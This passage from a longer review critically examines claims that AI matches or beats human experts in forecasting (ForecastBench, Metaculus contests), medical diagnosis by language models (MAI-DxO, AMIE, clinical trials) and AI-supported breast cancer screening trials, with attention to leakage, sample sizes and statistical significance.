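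Users also found absurd answers. The bot gave Iran a 35% chance of having a nuclear weapon before 2030 and a 30% chance before 2040, although the second period includes the first. It also gave a 15% chance of two Californian teams meeting in the basketball finals, which is impossible because all of California's teams play in the same half of the league.

Phan and colleagues had partly anticipated this criticism. They defined "superhuman" as about as accurate as a crowd, not better in every respect, and acknowledged that the bot's probabilities were sometimes inconsistent. They compared it to image classifiers that outperform people on a standard test but fail on images designed to fool them. They were also more cautious in the version posted for discussion, where they called the bot superhuman only "in a similar sense" to crowds. This answers the complaint about absurd forecasts, but not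 the one about leakage.

The only defence against the leakage charge in the discussion concerned dates. After a comment by AdamK, presumably the co-author Adam Khoja, the first critic rechecked the code and confirmed that it looked for tags showing when an article was last updated, but doubted that such tags were reliable. Metaculus staff invited the team to enter the bot in a live contest, where leakage would be impossible, and offered to pay its running costs.

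Later backtests (tests on past events) have been more careful but still leave room for doubt. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review, describes one in which AIA Forecaster scored 0.108 against 0.111 for the median superforecaster, where 0 is a perfect score. The system's developers measured leakage in 1.65% of search results. Even this little leakage could matter because the lead is so small. Leakage would explain the entire difference if it turned an average score of 0.111 into a 0 on fewer than 3% of questions. The developers also ran a live test against market prices, but they say its 64 questions were too few to show whether the system or the market was more accurate.

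### ForecastBench and the superforecasters of 2024

ForecastBench, run by the nonprofit Forecasting Research Institute, avoids leakage by asking only about the future. Systems receive 500 questions every two weeks, according to *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, 2025). Half are "dataset questions", which software generates from statistical series, such as whether riots in the Philippines will exceed their recent average. The other half are "market questions" from prediction markets and forecasting sites, such as whether the US will report 10,000 cases of H5 bird flu by a certain date. The two halves count equally towards the overall score.

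In October 2025, superforecasters led with a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.081, compared with 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5. Bastani and colleagues extended the trend in a straight line and projected that models would match superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

Parity came a few months earlier than the central estimate. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters' median. Cassi's system also became the first named AI entry to rank above that median on market questions. On dataset questions, 17 entries ranked above the median in preliminary results. The Institute thinks many AI systems probably outperform superforecasters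 on these questions, where looking up data and calculating base rates matter most.

The one-sided p-value for the overall comparison with Cassi was 0.41. The Institute acknowledges that the results fit parity better than AI superiority. As with Microsoft's translation system, "parity" here means only that the test found no significant difference.

The human forecasts are also old. Thirty-nine superforecasters answered the questions once, on 21 July 2024, and today's systems have answered none of the same questions, so ForecastBench compares each group with the market price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the published data, reports that on the 57 market questions from 2024 resolved so far, the superforecasters' median forecast scored 0.0830 and the market price 0.1003. Lower is better, so the humans beat the price by 0.0173. It also reports that Cassi's system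 beat the price by 0.0220 on later questions.

Cassi's advantage over the humans is therefore 0.0047, much less than the uncertainty in either figure. The 95% interval for the superforecasters' lead over the market runs from 0.0016 to 0.0354. The comparison also assumes that markets were equally hard to beat in both periods. If traders now use AI, prices may have become more accurate, which would make Cassi's task harder than the superforecasters' was.

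Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally work in teams and revise. Good Judgment has a financial interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but its objection is sound. The 2024 panel shows what superforecasters did in one sitting, and they could probably do better.

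A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 post objected that comparing one model with the median of a crowd is unfair to the model. That was reasonable for GPT-4.5, but Cassi's system combines forecasts from several models, so it is closer to a crowd itself. The Institute planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, which would at least let superforecasters and AI systems answer the same questions.

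### How much the market price helps

For each market question, the superforecasters and the systems on ForecastBench's main leaderboard saw the market price from ten days before forecasts were due. Some models copied it. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices, and that 26 of 122 matched exactly.

Dominus calculated the effect of copying on scores. ForecastBench now converts Brier scores to a scale from 0 to 100, on which always answering 50% earns 50 points. The figures below are for market questions in August 2026.

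| Forecaster | Score |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who submits the price unchanged | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters' median | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

The Institute's own models did barely better than an uninformed guess when they weren't given the market price, and when they were given it, they did worse than they would have by copying it. These models have simple instructions and no access to news, so the result is weak evidence about systems that can search the web. Cassi's system has no matching test without the price, so nobody can tell from ForecastBench how well it would do on a question that no market covers.

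Of 527 entries with enough data, 442 scored significantly worse than the market price. Dominus corrected for the number of entries, because a few of 527 will look good by luck, and after that correction none scored significantly better than the price. Cassi's system and the superforecasters pass the test without the correction, and Dominus argues that this is fair evidence for those two because other people had singled them out before the analysis. The superforecasters also had help from the price, and one wrote that "the current market price of 36% is about right".

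These scores can also change even when the forecasts stay the same. In April 2026, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* reported scores on market questions of 80.3 for superforecasters and 75.8 for the highest-scoring AI. The superforecasters' score later fell to 75.6 because the pool of questions used to set the scale had become harder, so scores from different months are not comparable.

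Good Judgment cites a *Financial Times* backtest on US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system did about as well as the market but relied heavily on market prices. Superforecasters, by contrast, gave a September 2025 cut a 100% chance while the market was in the low 90s. The cut happened, but one such question is weak evidence, because a 92% forecast would have scored only (1 − 0.92)² = 0.0064 worse on the Brier scale.

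### Professionals against bots at Metaculus

Metaculus's contests best meet the requirements for a fair comparison, because current humans and current bots answer the same questions over the same period. Metaculus chose its ten Pro Forecasters for their past accuracy and clear reasoning. In the spring 2026 contest, they answered 99 questions that the bots also received. The Pros had three days for each question and could discuss it, which addresses part of Good Judgment's objection. The bots forecast in the last 90 minutes and couldn't see the Pros' answers.

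Metaculus compared the Pros' combined forecast with that of the ten best bots. It picked those bots by their results on other questions, because picking them on the shared 99 would have rewarded luck. On a yes-or-no question, the bot team's score is

$$100 \times \ln\left(\frac{\text{bots' probability for what happened}}{\text{Pros' probability for what happened}}\right)$$

If the Pros give an event an 80% chance, the bots give it 76%, and it happens, the bots score about −5. A score of zero means the two were equally accurate. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, gives the latest figure.

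| Contest | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | roughly −6.5 to 6 |

The summer interval is estimated from Wilson's p-value of 0.935. The bots clearly improved between mid-2025 and 2026, but neither of the last two contests shows who is ahead. If the Pros' true advantage were the 1.25 points measured in spring, a contest would need about 800 questions to shrink its 95% margin to that size.

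The result also depends on selecting good bots. When Wilson combined all 274 bots in the summer contest, they scored −12.1. Individual Pros also still rank highest, with four of the ten beating every bot in summer, down from nine in spring. These individual rankings are less reliable than the team comparison, because with so many entrants, luck will misplace some. But they don't support the claim that any bot is better than the best human forecasters.

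In spring, Metaculus found that the bots were behind on yes-or-no questions (−2.5) and multiple-choice questions (−5.0) but ahead on numerical ones (+3.5). The samples were small, with only nine multiple-choice questions, but the lead on numerical questions fits the results for ForecastBench's dataset questions. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) suggests one reason is that an AI system can do in half an hour research that would take a person a week. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, adds that top human forecasters now use AI for research too. A contest between humans and AI may therefore partly compare people who use AI with AI working alone.

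In the open Metaculus Cup, AI systems held five of the top ten places, including first, on 20 August 2026. De Neufville calls such results closer to exhibitions than to strict head-to-head comparisons.

Alexander (2026) goes further in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writing that AI forecasters "equal or beat top human performance" on traditional questions. The evidence supports "equal" well, but so far it gives good support for "beat" only on questions about data series. Alexander thinks the next problem is conditional forecasts, such as how a Democratic election victory would change the chance of a stock market crash. These are much harder to check, because if the Democrats lose, nobody will find out what would have followed a win.

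## Medical diagnosis by language models: simulated cases and real patients

People can eventually check most forecasts against what happened, but nobody ever confirms many everyday diagnoses, because the patient recovers or goes to another doctor. Researchers therefore test medical AI mainly on old cases in which doctors established the diagnosis. Public claims go well beyond such tests. Landi (2026) reports in *RFK Jr.'s AI claims spark physician backlash* that Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, said AI could give patients a second opinion "much better informed than any doctor in the country".

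The studies don't test whether language models diagnose better than the best human experts, because most compare AI with generalists. AI's measured advantage has also been largest in simulated cases and smallest in a trial that followed real patients, though the systems and clinicians differed between studies too.

### How Microsoft turned written cases into encounters

In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system it announced under the title *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). MAI-DxO directs existing language models to act as a panel of physicians who propose diagnoses, argue about them and choose the next test.

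The hardest test cases were 304 difficult diagnoses written up in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, a 2025 preprint, describes how Microsoft turned each write-up into a simulated encounter. The physician or AI system reads a short summary, then asks questions and orders tests until ready to name a diagnosis. A separate language model, the gatekeeper, has the full case and reveals a finding only in reply to a specific request. If the write-up doesn't include the requested result, the gatekeeper makes up a plausible one. Every visit and test adds to an estimated bill. Another model then uses a scoring guide to grade the final diagnosis against the published one.

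This kind of simulated case is harder than an exam question because the solver has to decide what to ask. But it doesn't measure skill at examining patients, which is part of a doctor's work. A solver who requests an examination of the abdomen is told what the original doctors felt.

MAI-DxO named the right diagnosis in 83% of these cases, according to 박 (2026), in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*. Physicians who could use textbooks and internet searches scored 36%, and physicians without references scored 22%. On more typical cases, from a database of American emergency department records, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

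Physicians were 22% accurate without references and 36% accurate when they could look things up, so the comparison depends on the conditions. When Microsoft first announced MAI-DxO, King and Nori (2025) wrote in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* that its accuracy was more than four times that of experienced physicians. Those physicians had no colleagues, textbooks or internet access. In the newer results, MAI-DxO is 3.8 times as accurate as physicians without references but only 2.3 times as accurate as those who could look things up.

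Much of MAI-DxO's accuracy comes from the underlying models. In the preprint, OpenAI's o3 scored 78.6% by itself at an estimated $7,850 per case. MAI-DxO's simulated panel scored 79.9% at $2,397 in one setting and 85.5% at $7,184 in another. It raised the accuracy of models from several companies by an average of 11 points. The best results in 2026 came from GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The journal cases were already in print when the preprint appeared in June 2025, so a model trained later could have had them and their answers in its training data. Contamination is less of a concern for the emergency records, which researchers need permission to use.

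### Generalists working alone

The physicians in the journal cases were internists and general practitioners. In a hospital, such patients would usually go to specialists or a team from several departments, and IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026) points out that no specialists took part. A generalist who suspects a rare blood disease and calls a haematologist has made a good decision but would get no credit for it in this test. The comparison was also between a simulated panel and doctors working separately.

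The study therefore supports the claim that, in simulated versions of very hard cases, MAI-DxO names the diagnosis more often than generalists with reference materials do. To support a claim about the best experts, Microsoft would have to give each case to specialists in the relevant disease, and ideally to a hospital team as well.

The emergency cases are closer to a fair comparison, because they resemble what ordinary hospital doctors see. But the human score depends heavily on how researchers set up the task. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), a comment in *Nature Medicine*, summarises another simulation built from American hospital records, by Ferber and colleagues. The simulation covered only eight diagnoses, and ten physicians got 78.1% of 311 cases right, against 87.8% for the AI. The AI led by about 10 percentage points there, compared with 33 in Microsoft's study.

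Neither simulation could show whether patients would do better. Microsoft has arranged a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

### AMIE and patient-actors

Google's AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) gets its information from a person instead of a gatekeeper program. Actors play patients in prepared scenarios and chat by text with either AMIE or a primary care physician. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* lists three randomised studies of this kind.

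| Study | Physicians | Measure | Physicians' score | AI's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tu and colleagues (2025), 159 scenarios | 20 | Correct diagnosis ranked first | 66% | 78% |
| Saab and colleagues (2026), with skin images, heart tracings and documents | 19 | Correct diagnosis among the top three | 68% | 80% |
| Liévin and colleagues (2026), 100 scenarios with several visits | 21 | Appropriate plan at the first visit | 72% | 95% |

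In the first study, specialists also judged how well AMIE and the physicians drew out the patient's complaint. They rated AMIE favourably in 97% of consultations and the physicians in 50%. This is evidence that a model can take a medical history, which many doctors had expected to remain a human skill.

The format favoured AMIE, however. Primary care physicians seldom diagnose strangers by typing, and in a text chat they could not hear the patient's tone of voice or do a physical examination. They may have done worse partly because they typed slowly and asked short questions. Repeating the study with the physicians on video calls would show whether this was so. Actors are also easier to diagnose than real patients in one respect, because the researchers chose a definite answer for every scenario, while a real patient may have two illnesses at once or none.

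### Real records and real visits

Brodeur and colleagues (2026), in *Science*, gave OpenAI's o1 the written records of 76 real emergency patients and asked for a second opinion. At triage, when doctors have the least information, the model was right or nearly right in 67.1% of cases (51 patients) and a physician in 55.3% (42 patients), a difference of nine patients. If the two sets of answers were independent, the 95% margin on the difference would be about 15 points either way, which is larger than the model's lead. Both sides saw the same patients, which probably narrows the margin, but 76 cases is still a small sample. The study scored only the diagnoses and did not measure what happened to the patients.

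In an earlier study, Zeltzer and colleagues examined 461 online urgent-care visits in which an AI program itself questioned each patient by chat and recommended treatment. A physician with access to the program's advice then saw the patient. Reviewers rated the program's recommendations higher than the physicians'.

Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* lists several reasons for caution. The visits mostly concerned simple respiratory and urinary complaints, the reviewers knew the source of the advice, and the program made no recommendation in 21% of cases because its confidence was too low. Doctors have to handle those cases too, and they may well be the difficult ones. Physicians also may not have read the recommendations available to them.

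### The Penda Health trial

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have less training than doctors, see most of the patients. Penda's tool, AI Consult, used OpenAI's GPT-4o to read the officers' notes during a visit and show a green, yellow or red signal. Red meant the officer should reconsider. The officers still made every decision.

A 2025 study of nearly 40,000 visits found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors when clinicians used an AI decision support tool, according to Devex's *Africa's AI health moment is here*. A randomised trial then tested whether the tool improved patients' outcomes. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, published in 2026, reports on the trial, which covered 9,691 patients at 16 clinics. The researchers randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to work with the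 tool and 51 to work without it. The main endpoint was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the group without it. After statistical adjustment, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Because the raw failure rate was slightly higher with AI while the adjusted odds were lower, even the direction of the effect is uncertain. The researchers found no sign of harm and concluded that any benefit was probably modest.

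The medical reference service epocrates reports that in Kenya, reviewers who didn't know which officers had the AI tool found more complete notes, more appropriate diagnoses and sounder treatment plans in the AI group. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji cites medicine's decades of work on quality improvement as a reason for caution about predictions that AI alone will soon provide the best care. People who work on quality improvement traditionally measure the process of care separately from its outcomes, and in Kenya only the process clearly improved.

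One reason for the difference may be that most people who visit a primary care clinic get better anyway. If 2% of treatments fail, a trial needs about 10,800 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 1.5%, and more if it accounts for each officer treating many patients. The Penda trial had fewer than half that number. Its 14-day follow-up was also short. One clinical officer told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool had helped her catch a baby's heart defect she would otherwise have missed, but missing it might not have caused a treatment failure within two weeks.

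The trial provides little evidence about whether AI outperforms experts, because it compared clinical officers with and without an older model, and no patient received care from the AI alone. But it is the only study here that randomised clinicians and then measured their patients' outcomes, and it shows that diagnostic quality can improve without a measurable improvement in health.

### When members of the public use the chatbot

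In February 2026, Bean and colleagues at Oxford published a study of people using chatbots without a clinician. They gave nearly 1,300 members of the British public written medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and where to seek care. When given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time. People who consulted the same models named a relevant condition less than 35% of the time, no better than a comparison group who used their usual sources.

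A score for the model alone can't support a claim about what a chatbot does for its users. Such a claim requires testing the model together with the person who supplies the facts and acts on the answer. Anyone who claims that "the chatbot diagnoses better than a doctor" should specify who describes the symptoms, because a doctor who writes up a case has already picked out the facts that matter.

Two defenders of autonomous medical AI, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and Abe Baker-Butler, call this "just a bad study" in a reply that appears in Wachter's *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (2026). They object that the participants were describing someone else's illness. One participant reported the worst headache of a patient's life as a "bad headache", which a person in that much pain would be unlikely to do.

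The objection has some force, but it also applies to the AMIE results that Emanuel and Baker-Butler cite as evidence against the Oxford study. AMIE's patient-actors were also describing illnesses they didn't have. The results more likely differ because Google built AMIE to ask questions and tested it with trained actors, whereas the Oxford participants were untrained people using general chatbots. Intermediaries are also common in medicine. Parents describe their children's symptoms, and carers speak for people with dementia.

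### The argument that AI alone will beat doctors who use AI

On 17 August 2026 the medical journal *JAMA* published an opinion article by Emanuel, Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla. It argued that AI working alone will soon provide better care than physicians who use AI, at least for tasks that need no physical procedure. The argument has four steps:

1. AI already rivals or outperforms physicians at gathering information, diagnosing, choosing tests, prescribing and managing chronic disease.
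2. When AI alone is better than people alone, adding a person makes the result worse.
3. Physicians won't become better supervisors, because they distrust good advice and lose skills as they rely on AI.
4. Models keep improving, so autonomous AI will probably be ready for some, maybe many, medical workflows by 2030.

Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) bases its claim about current ability on AMIE, MAI-DxO and similar studies. One study it describes used 377 complex cases. The first diagnosis on o3's list was correct in 60% of them, compared with 15.9% for 20 internists who worked through 302 of the cases. The article also cites a 2023 randomised trial in which people with diabetes who used a voice-based AI reached their best insulin dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 under standard care. That trial is better evidence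 about patients, but part of the gain may come from adjusting doses without waiting for an appointment rather than from better judgement. The article acknowledges that most of its evidence comes from simulations and that a few recent studies found physicians as good as AI or better.

In a 2024 analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them medical, pairing people with AI improved results when the people were better than the AI and worsened them when the AI was better. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* summarises three medical studies that show this pattern.

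| Task | Physicians | Physicians with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning, six written cases | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Treatment decisions, five written cases | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| Correct diagnosis among ten suggestions, 302 hard cases | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% |

The physicians did better with AI than without it each time, but never as well as the AI alone. For treatment decisions, they trailed it by only 0.7 points. The *JAMA* article also cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, which found that physicians working with AI did no better than AI alone. This finding is a reason to doubt that supervision helps, but it doesn't show that it does harm.

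Simple arithmetic shows what the harm depends on. Suppose the AI is right in a share *a* of cases. A supervising doctor spoils a share *s* of its right answers and repairs a share *r* of its wrong ones. Their joint accuracy is

$$a(1-s) + (1-a)\,r$$

The doctor's supervision raises accuracy above *a* only if (1 − *a*)*r* is greater than *as*. If the AI is right 90% of the time, the doctor must correct wrong answers at more than nine times the rate at which they spoil right ones. A doctor who corrects 30% of the wrong answers and spoils 5% of the right ones lowers accuracy from 90% to 88.5%. The required ratio rises as the AI improves, so supervision does become harder to justify on accuracy alone, as the paper argues.

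But a hospital could change *s* and *r*, for example by letting doctors overrule the AI only after a second opinion. Errors also differ in seriousness. If the repaired errors would have killed patients and the spoiled answers would have caused a week of mild symptoms, the less accurate arrangement is better. The same *Nature Medicine* comment cites a test of 31 language models in which recommendations could have caused severe harm in up to 22.2% of cases, so potentially severe errors are not always rare.

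The evidence that physicians supervise AI poorly is mixed. epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) reports that people distrusted algorithmic advice in 75% of studies on the subject, and that experts distrusted it most. There is also evidence that doctors who perform colonoscopies with AI assistance lose skill. Neither finding shows that training couldn't help. The paper makes an exception for radiology, where it argues that doctors and AI still work best together.

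They also dismiss an analysis of 83 studies that found no clear AI advantage, because 80 of those studies used older versions of ChatGPT. Their starkest example of AI alone outperforming doctors with AI, the 92% against 76% in the table, also comes from an old model, GPT-4. Treating the two differently is partly justified, because if an old model already beats doctors, a newer one probably does too, while an old model's failure is weak evidence about newer ones. But doctors may work with AI differently as models improve, so the 76% may be out of date.

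Two of the four authors have a commercial stake. Neal Khosla is chief executive of Curai Health, an AI clinic company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in Curai and OpenAI.

### The replies from Whyte and Wachter

In *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (Owens, 2026), John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, asked whether someone with chest pain would really want a language model to treat them in an emergency room. He also said that "simply performing a diagnostic test" isn't the practice of medicine. His question is about what patients want, which matters but doesn't show that doctors diagnose more accurately. His point about the scope of medicine is stronger, because the *JAMA* article covers five tasks and a doctor's job includes many others.

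Robert Wachter, a physician who writes about AI in medicine, accepted more of the argument in *On Straw Men and Doormen*. He agreed that AI will often outperform doctors when given a curated set of facts, and that doctors who intervene may make things worse. But he argued that patients usually don't know which facts matter, citing the Oxford study. The doorman in the title stands for a worker whose employer replaces him with an automatic door and only then notices what else he did.

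Emanuel and Baker-Butler cited AMIE and the 461 urgent-care visits in response to the point about curated facts. They answered the doorman comparison by saying that keeping a doorman doesn't cause deaths, while keeping doctors in charge may. They cited an estimate that American doctors make about 12 million wrong diagnoses a year. That estimate shows how much room there is for improvement, but not how many of those patients an AI would have diagnosed correctly, or which other patients it would have misdiagnosed.

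Wachter now expects AI to learn to pick out the important facts from messy real cases, so the remaining dispute is mostly about the other things doctors do and whether patients will keep valuing them. Two other physicians, Parsons and Rodman, argue that someone must also answer for the outcome. *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (UVA Research News, 2026) reports their view that AI can't take on that responsibility however accurate it becomes. Greater accuracy wouldn't refute this argument, but following it would then expose patients to more errors that AI could have avoided.

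A direct test of the *JAMA* prediction would randomly assign patients to a physician, a physician with AI, or AI alone, and then follow their health. The AI-alone group would be the hardest to set up because regulation and liability rules generally assume that a human is supervising.

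## Breast cancer screening: randomised trials with patient outcomes

Researchers have come closest to a randomised trial of AI against experts, with patient outcomes, in breast screening. In Sweden, they randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to have their mammograms (breast X-rays) read with or without AI, then counted the cancers that screening had missed. No group relied on AI alone, so the trial can't show that AI outperforms radiologists. The claim that it does made headlines the year before the trial began, but was based on stored images.

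### Google's claim of 2020

Women without symptoms attend screening every one to three years. If a radiologist sees something suspicious, the clinic recalls the woman for more tests, and a biopsy usually settles whether she has cancer. Two measures describe a reader's accuracy:

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{\text{cancers flagged}}{\text{all cancers}} \qquad \text{specificity} = \frac{\text{healthy women cleared}}{\text{all healthy women}}$$

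A reader who recalled everyone would have a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of zero, so a claim that a system is better has to cover both measures.

*International evaluation of an AI system for breast cancer screening* (McKinney et al., 2020) compared a Google program's readings of stored mammograms from 25,856 British and 3,097 American women with the radiologists' original readings. The program's false-alarm rate was 1.2 percentage points lower in Britain and 5.7 points lower in the US, and its rate of missed cancers was 2.7 and 9.4 points lower, respectively. The program also outperformed all six American radiologists who read 500 of the mammograms for the study.

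The British figures compare the program with the first reader alone, which is a weak comparator because two people read each mammogram in Britain and others may settle disagreements. McKinney and colleagues claimed only that the program was no worse than the second reader and the final joint decision, within a margin of five percentage points. Beating six radiologists doesn't establish much either, because a system better than 88.5% of radiologists would beat all six in a random sample about 48% of the time.

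Other researchers could not check the program itself. Haibe-Kains and colleagues (2020), in *Transparency and reproducibility in artificial intelligence*, objected that the Google team had published neither its code nor enough detail to rebuild the model.

### Why stored mammograms mislead

Most women who have a biopsy after screening have one because a radiologist recalled them. If a program flags a cancer that the radiologists missed, nobody looks for it, and the flag looks like a false alarm in the stored record unless the cancer turns up later. It may appear at the next screening, or before then as an interval cancer, meaning one diagnosed between screening rounds after a screen that found nothing. Some interval cancers were visible on the earlier mammogram, while others grew afterwards.

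Whether a program or a human reader appears better at detecting cancer can depend on which cancers are counted. *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population* reports a comparison in which a program and the first human reader each flagged 1,301 of 2,041 cancers.

| Cancers counted | First reader | AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| Found at screening (1,479) | 85.3% | 78.6% |
| Interval cancers (562) | 6.9% | 24.7% |

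A study that counted only the cancers found at screening would have put the radiologist well ahead, because human readers had by definition caught those cancers.

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) evaluated an updated version of Google's program on 115,973 British screenings. The program's sensitivity was 91.3% for screen-detected cancers alone, but 54.1% when the count also included cancers found in the 39 months after each screening. The first human reader's sensitivity on this wider count was 43.7%. The program also recalled more women, 6.5% against 5.5%, so part of its higher sensitivity came from a lower threshold for suspicion.

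Long follow-up can also make a program look more accurate than it is. Google's program flagged 25% of the women who later had an interval cancer, but only 58% of those flags marked the right spot. The other flags count as successes, although doctors following them would have looked in the wrong place.

A correct flag helps only if someone acts on it. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, tested this by having 22 readers settle the disputed cases. Before this step, the program and the first human reader together flagged 32.4% of interval cancers, compared with 15.4% for two humans. Afterwards, the figures were 8.8% and 5.9%. The readers correctly dismissed most of the program's false alarms, but they also dismissed many of its correct flags. Digital Health's *Google AI outperforms human doctors in detecting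 breast cancer* covers both papers, but its headline fits only the first. In the second, replacing one reader with AI saved work but did not find cancers noticeably earlier.

### What the Swedish trial did

The Swedish trial, MASAI, avoids much of this problem because radiologists saw the program's output and could recall women based on it. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that software at four sites randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two ways of reading their mammograms between April 2021 and December 2022.

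In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is standard in Europe. In the other group, the commercial program Transpara first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10, with roughly a tenth of mammograms at each score. One radiologist read each mammogram that scored 1 to 9, and two read each that scored 10. For scores of 8 and above, the program also marked suspicious areas, which the radiologists were supposed to reveal only after reading the images unaided. Their instructions were to recall women in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was obviously a false alarm, but they always made the final decision.

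Eleven of the 16 radiologists in the trial read more than 5,000 screening mammograms a year. The radiologists knew which group they were reading for, which may have affected how carefully they read. The women did not know their group.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the main result after two years of follow-up. The interval-cancer counts below are the published rates multiplied by the size of each group.

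| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Recalled women without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | about 82 | about 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The detection rate was 29% higher in the AI group (95% interval 9% to 51%). Radiologists did 44% fewer readings for that group, and the number of false alarms was nearly the same in both groups.

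### Non-inferiority and superiority

Finding more cancers at screening does not necessarily benefit patients, so MASAI's primary outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The ratio of the rates was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18).

The researchers had decided in advance to accept the new workflow if they could rule out an interval-cancer rate more than 20% higher. MASAI passed this non-inferiority test because the whole confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates lies below 1.20. A superiority test would have required it to lie entirely below 1.00. MASAI doesn't meet that standard, since its data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026) nevertheless reports that AI "achieved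 a 12% reduction" in interval cancers.

Unlike Microsoft's test of translation parity, a non-inferiority test is harder to pass with a small sample, because a small trial has a wide confidence interval. Choosing the margin still requires a judgement about how much harm to accept in return for less work. Here, a 20% margin would mean one additional interval cancer for about every 2,800 women screened.

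A trial would need nearly 600,000 women in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true 12% reduction in the interval-cancer rate. Showing an effect on deaths would probably take even longer. MASAI's senior author, Kristina Lång, told Live Science, in *'A second set of eyes'*, that the interval-cancer rate is "a very good surrogate measure of breast cancer mortality". That is a reasonable argument for using it, but MASAI did not measure mortality.

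### PRAIM, a larger study without randomisation

A German study called PRAIM covered 461,818 women, 119 radiologists and five makes of X-ray machine, so its results should apply more widely than those from one Swedish region. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, report that radiologists detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.7 without, an increase of 17.6% (95% interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The whole interval is above zero, so the result passed both the non-inferiority test, which allowed for up to 10% fewer cancers detected, and the superiority test.

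The program, made by the German company Vara, labelled more than half of the mammograms "normal". It also warned radiologists when they were about to clear one it had rated highly suspicious. Radiologists found 204 cancers after accepting these warnings. They also found 20 cancers in mammograms that the program had labelled normal.

PRAIM's weakness is that radiologists chose when to use the AI software. Some used it for mammograms already labelled normal and switched to their usual software for the rest, which left more of the suspicious cases in the control group. Eisemann and colleagues had to change their analysis plan to correct for this. Before the correction, the AI group's detection rate was about 8% higher than the control group's, and its recall rate was 16% higher. After the correction, the difference in detection rates more than doubled, and the AI group's recall rate was 2.5%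 lower.

The correction is sensible and held up under several checks. But a result that depends this much on a statistical model is weaker evidence than MASAI's result, even though it comes from four times as many women.

### Are the extra cancers worth finding?

Some cancers would never have caused symptoms in a woman's lifetime. Finding one is called overdiagnosis, and it harms her because she may have surgery or radiotherapy she didn't need. Doctors can't tell which individual cancers these are.

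In MASAI, screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Random assignment should have given both groups a similar number of cancers, which leaves a difference of 65 to explain. Some of it may be chance, some probably comes from cancers found early that would otherwise have been detected at the next screening, and the rest may be overdiagnosis.

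The rise in sensitivity doesn't resolve this, because every additional cancer detected at screening raises sensitivity, even if the cancer is harmless. If the AI group had had the same 93 interval cancers as the control group, its sensitivity would still have been 338/(338 + 93), or 78.4%, and more than two thirds of the improvement would have remained.

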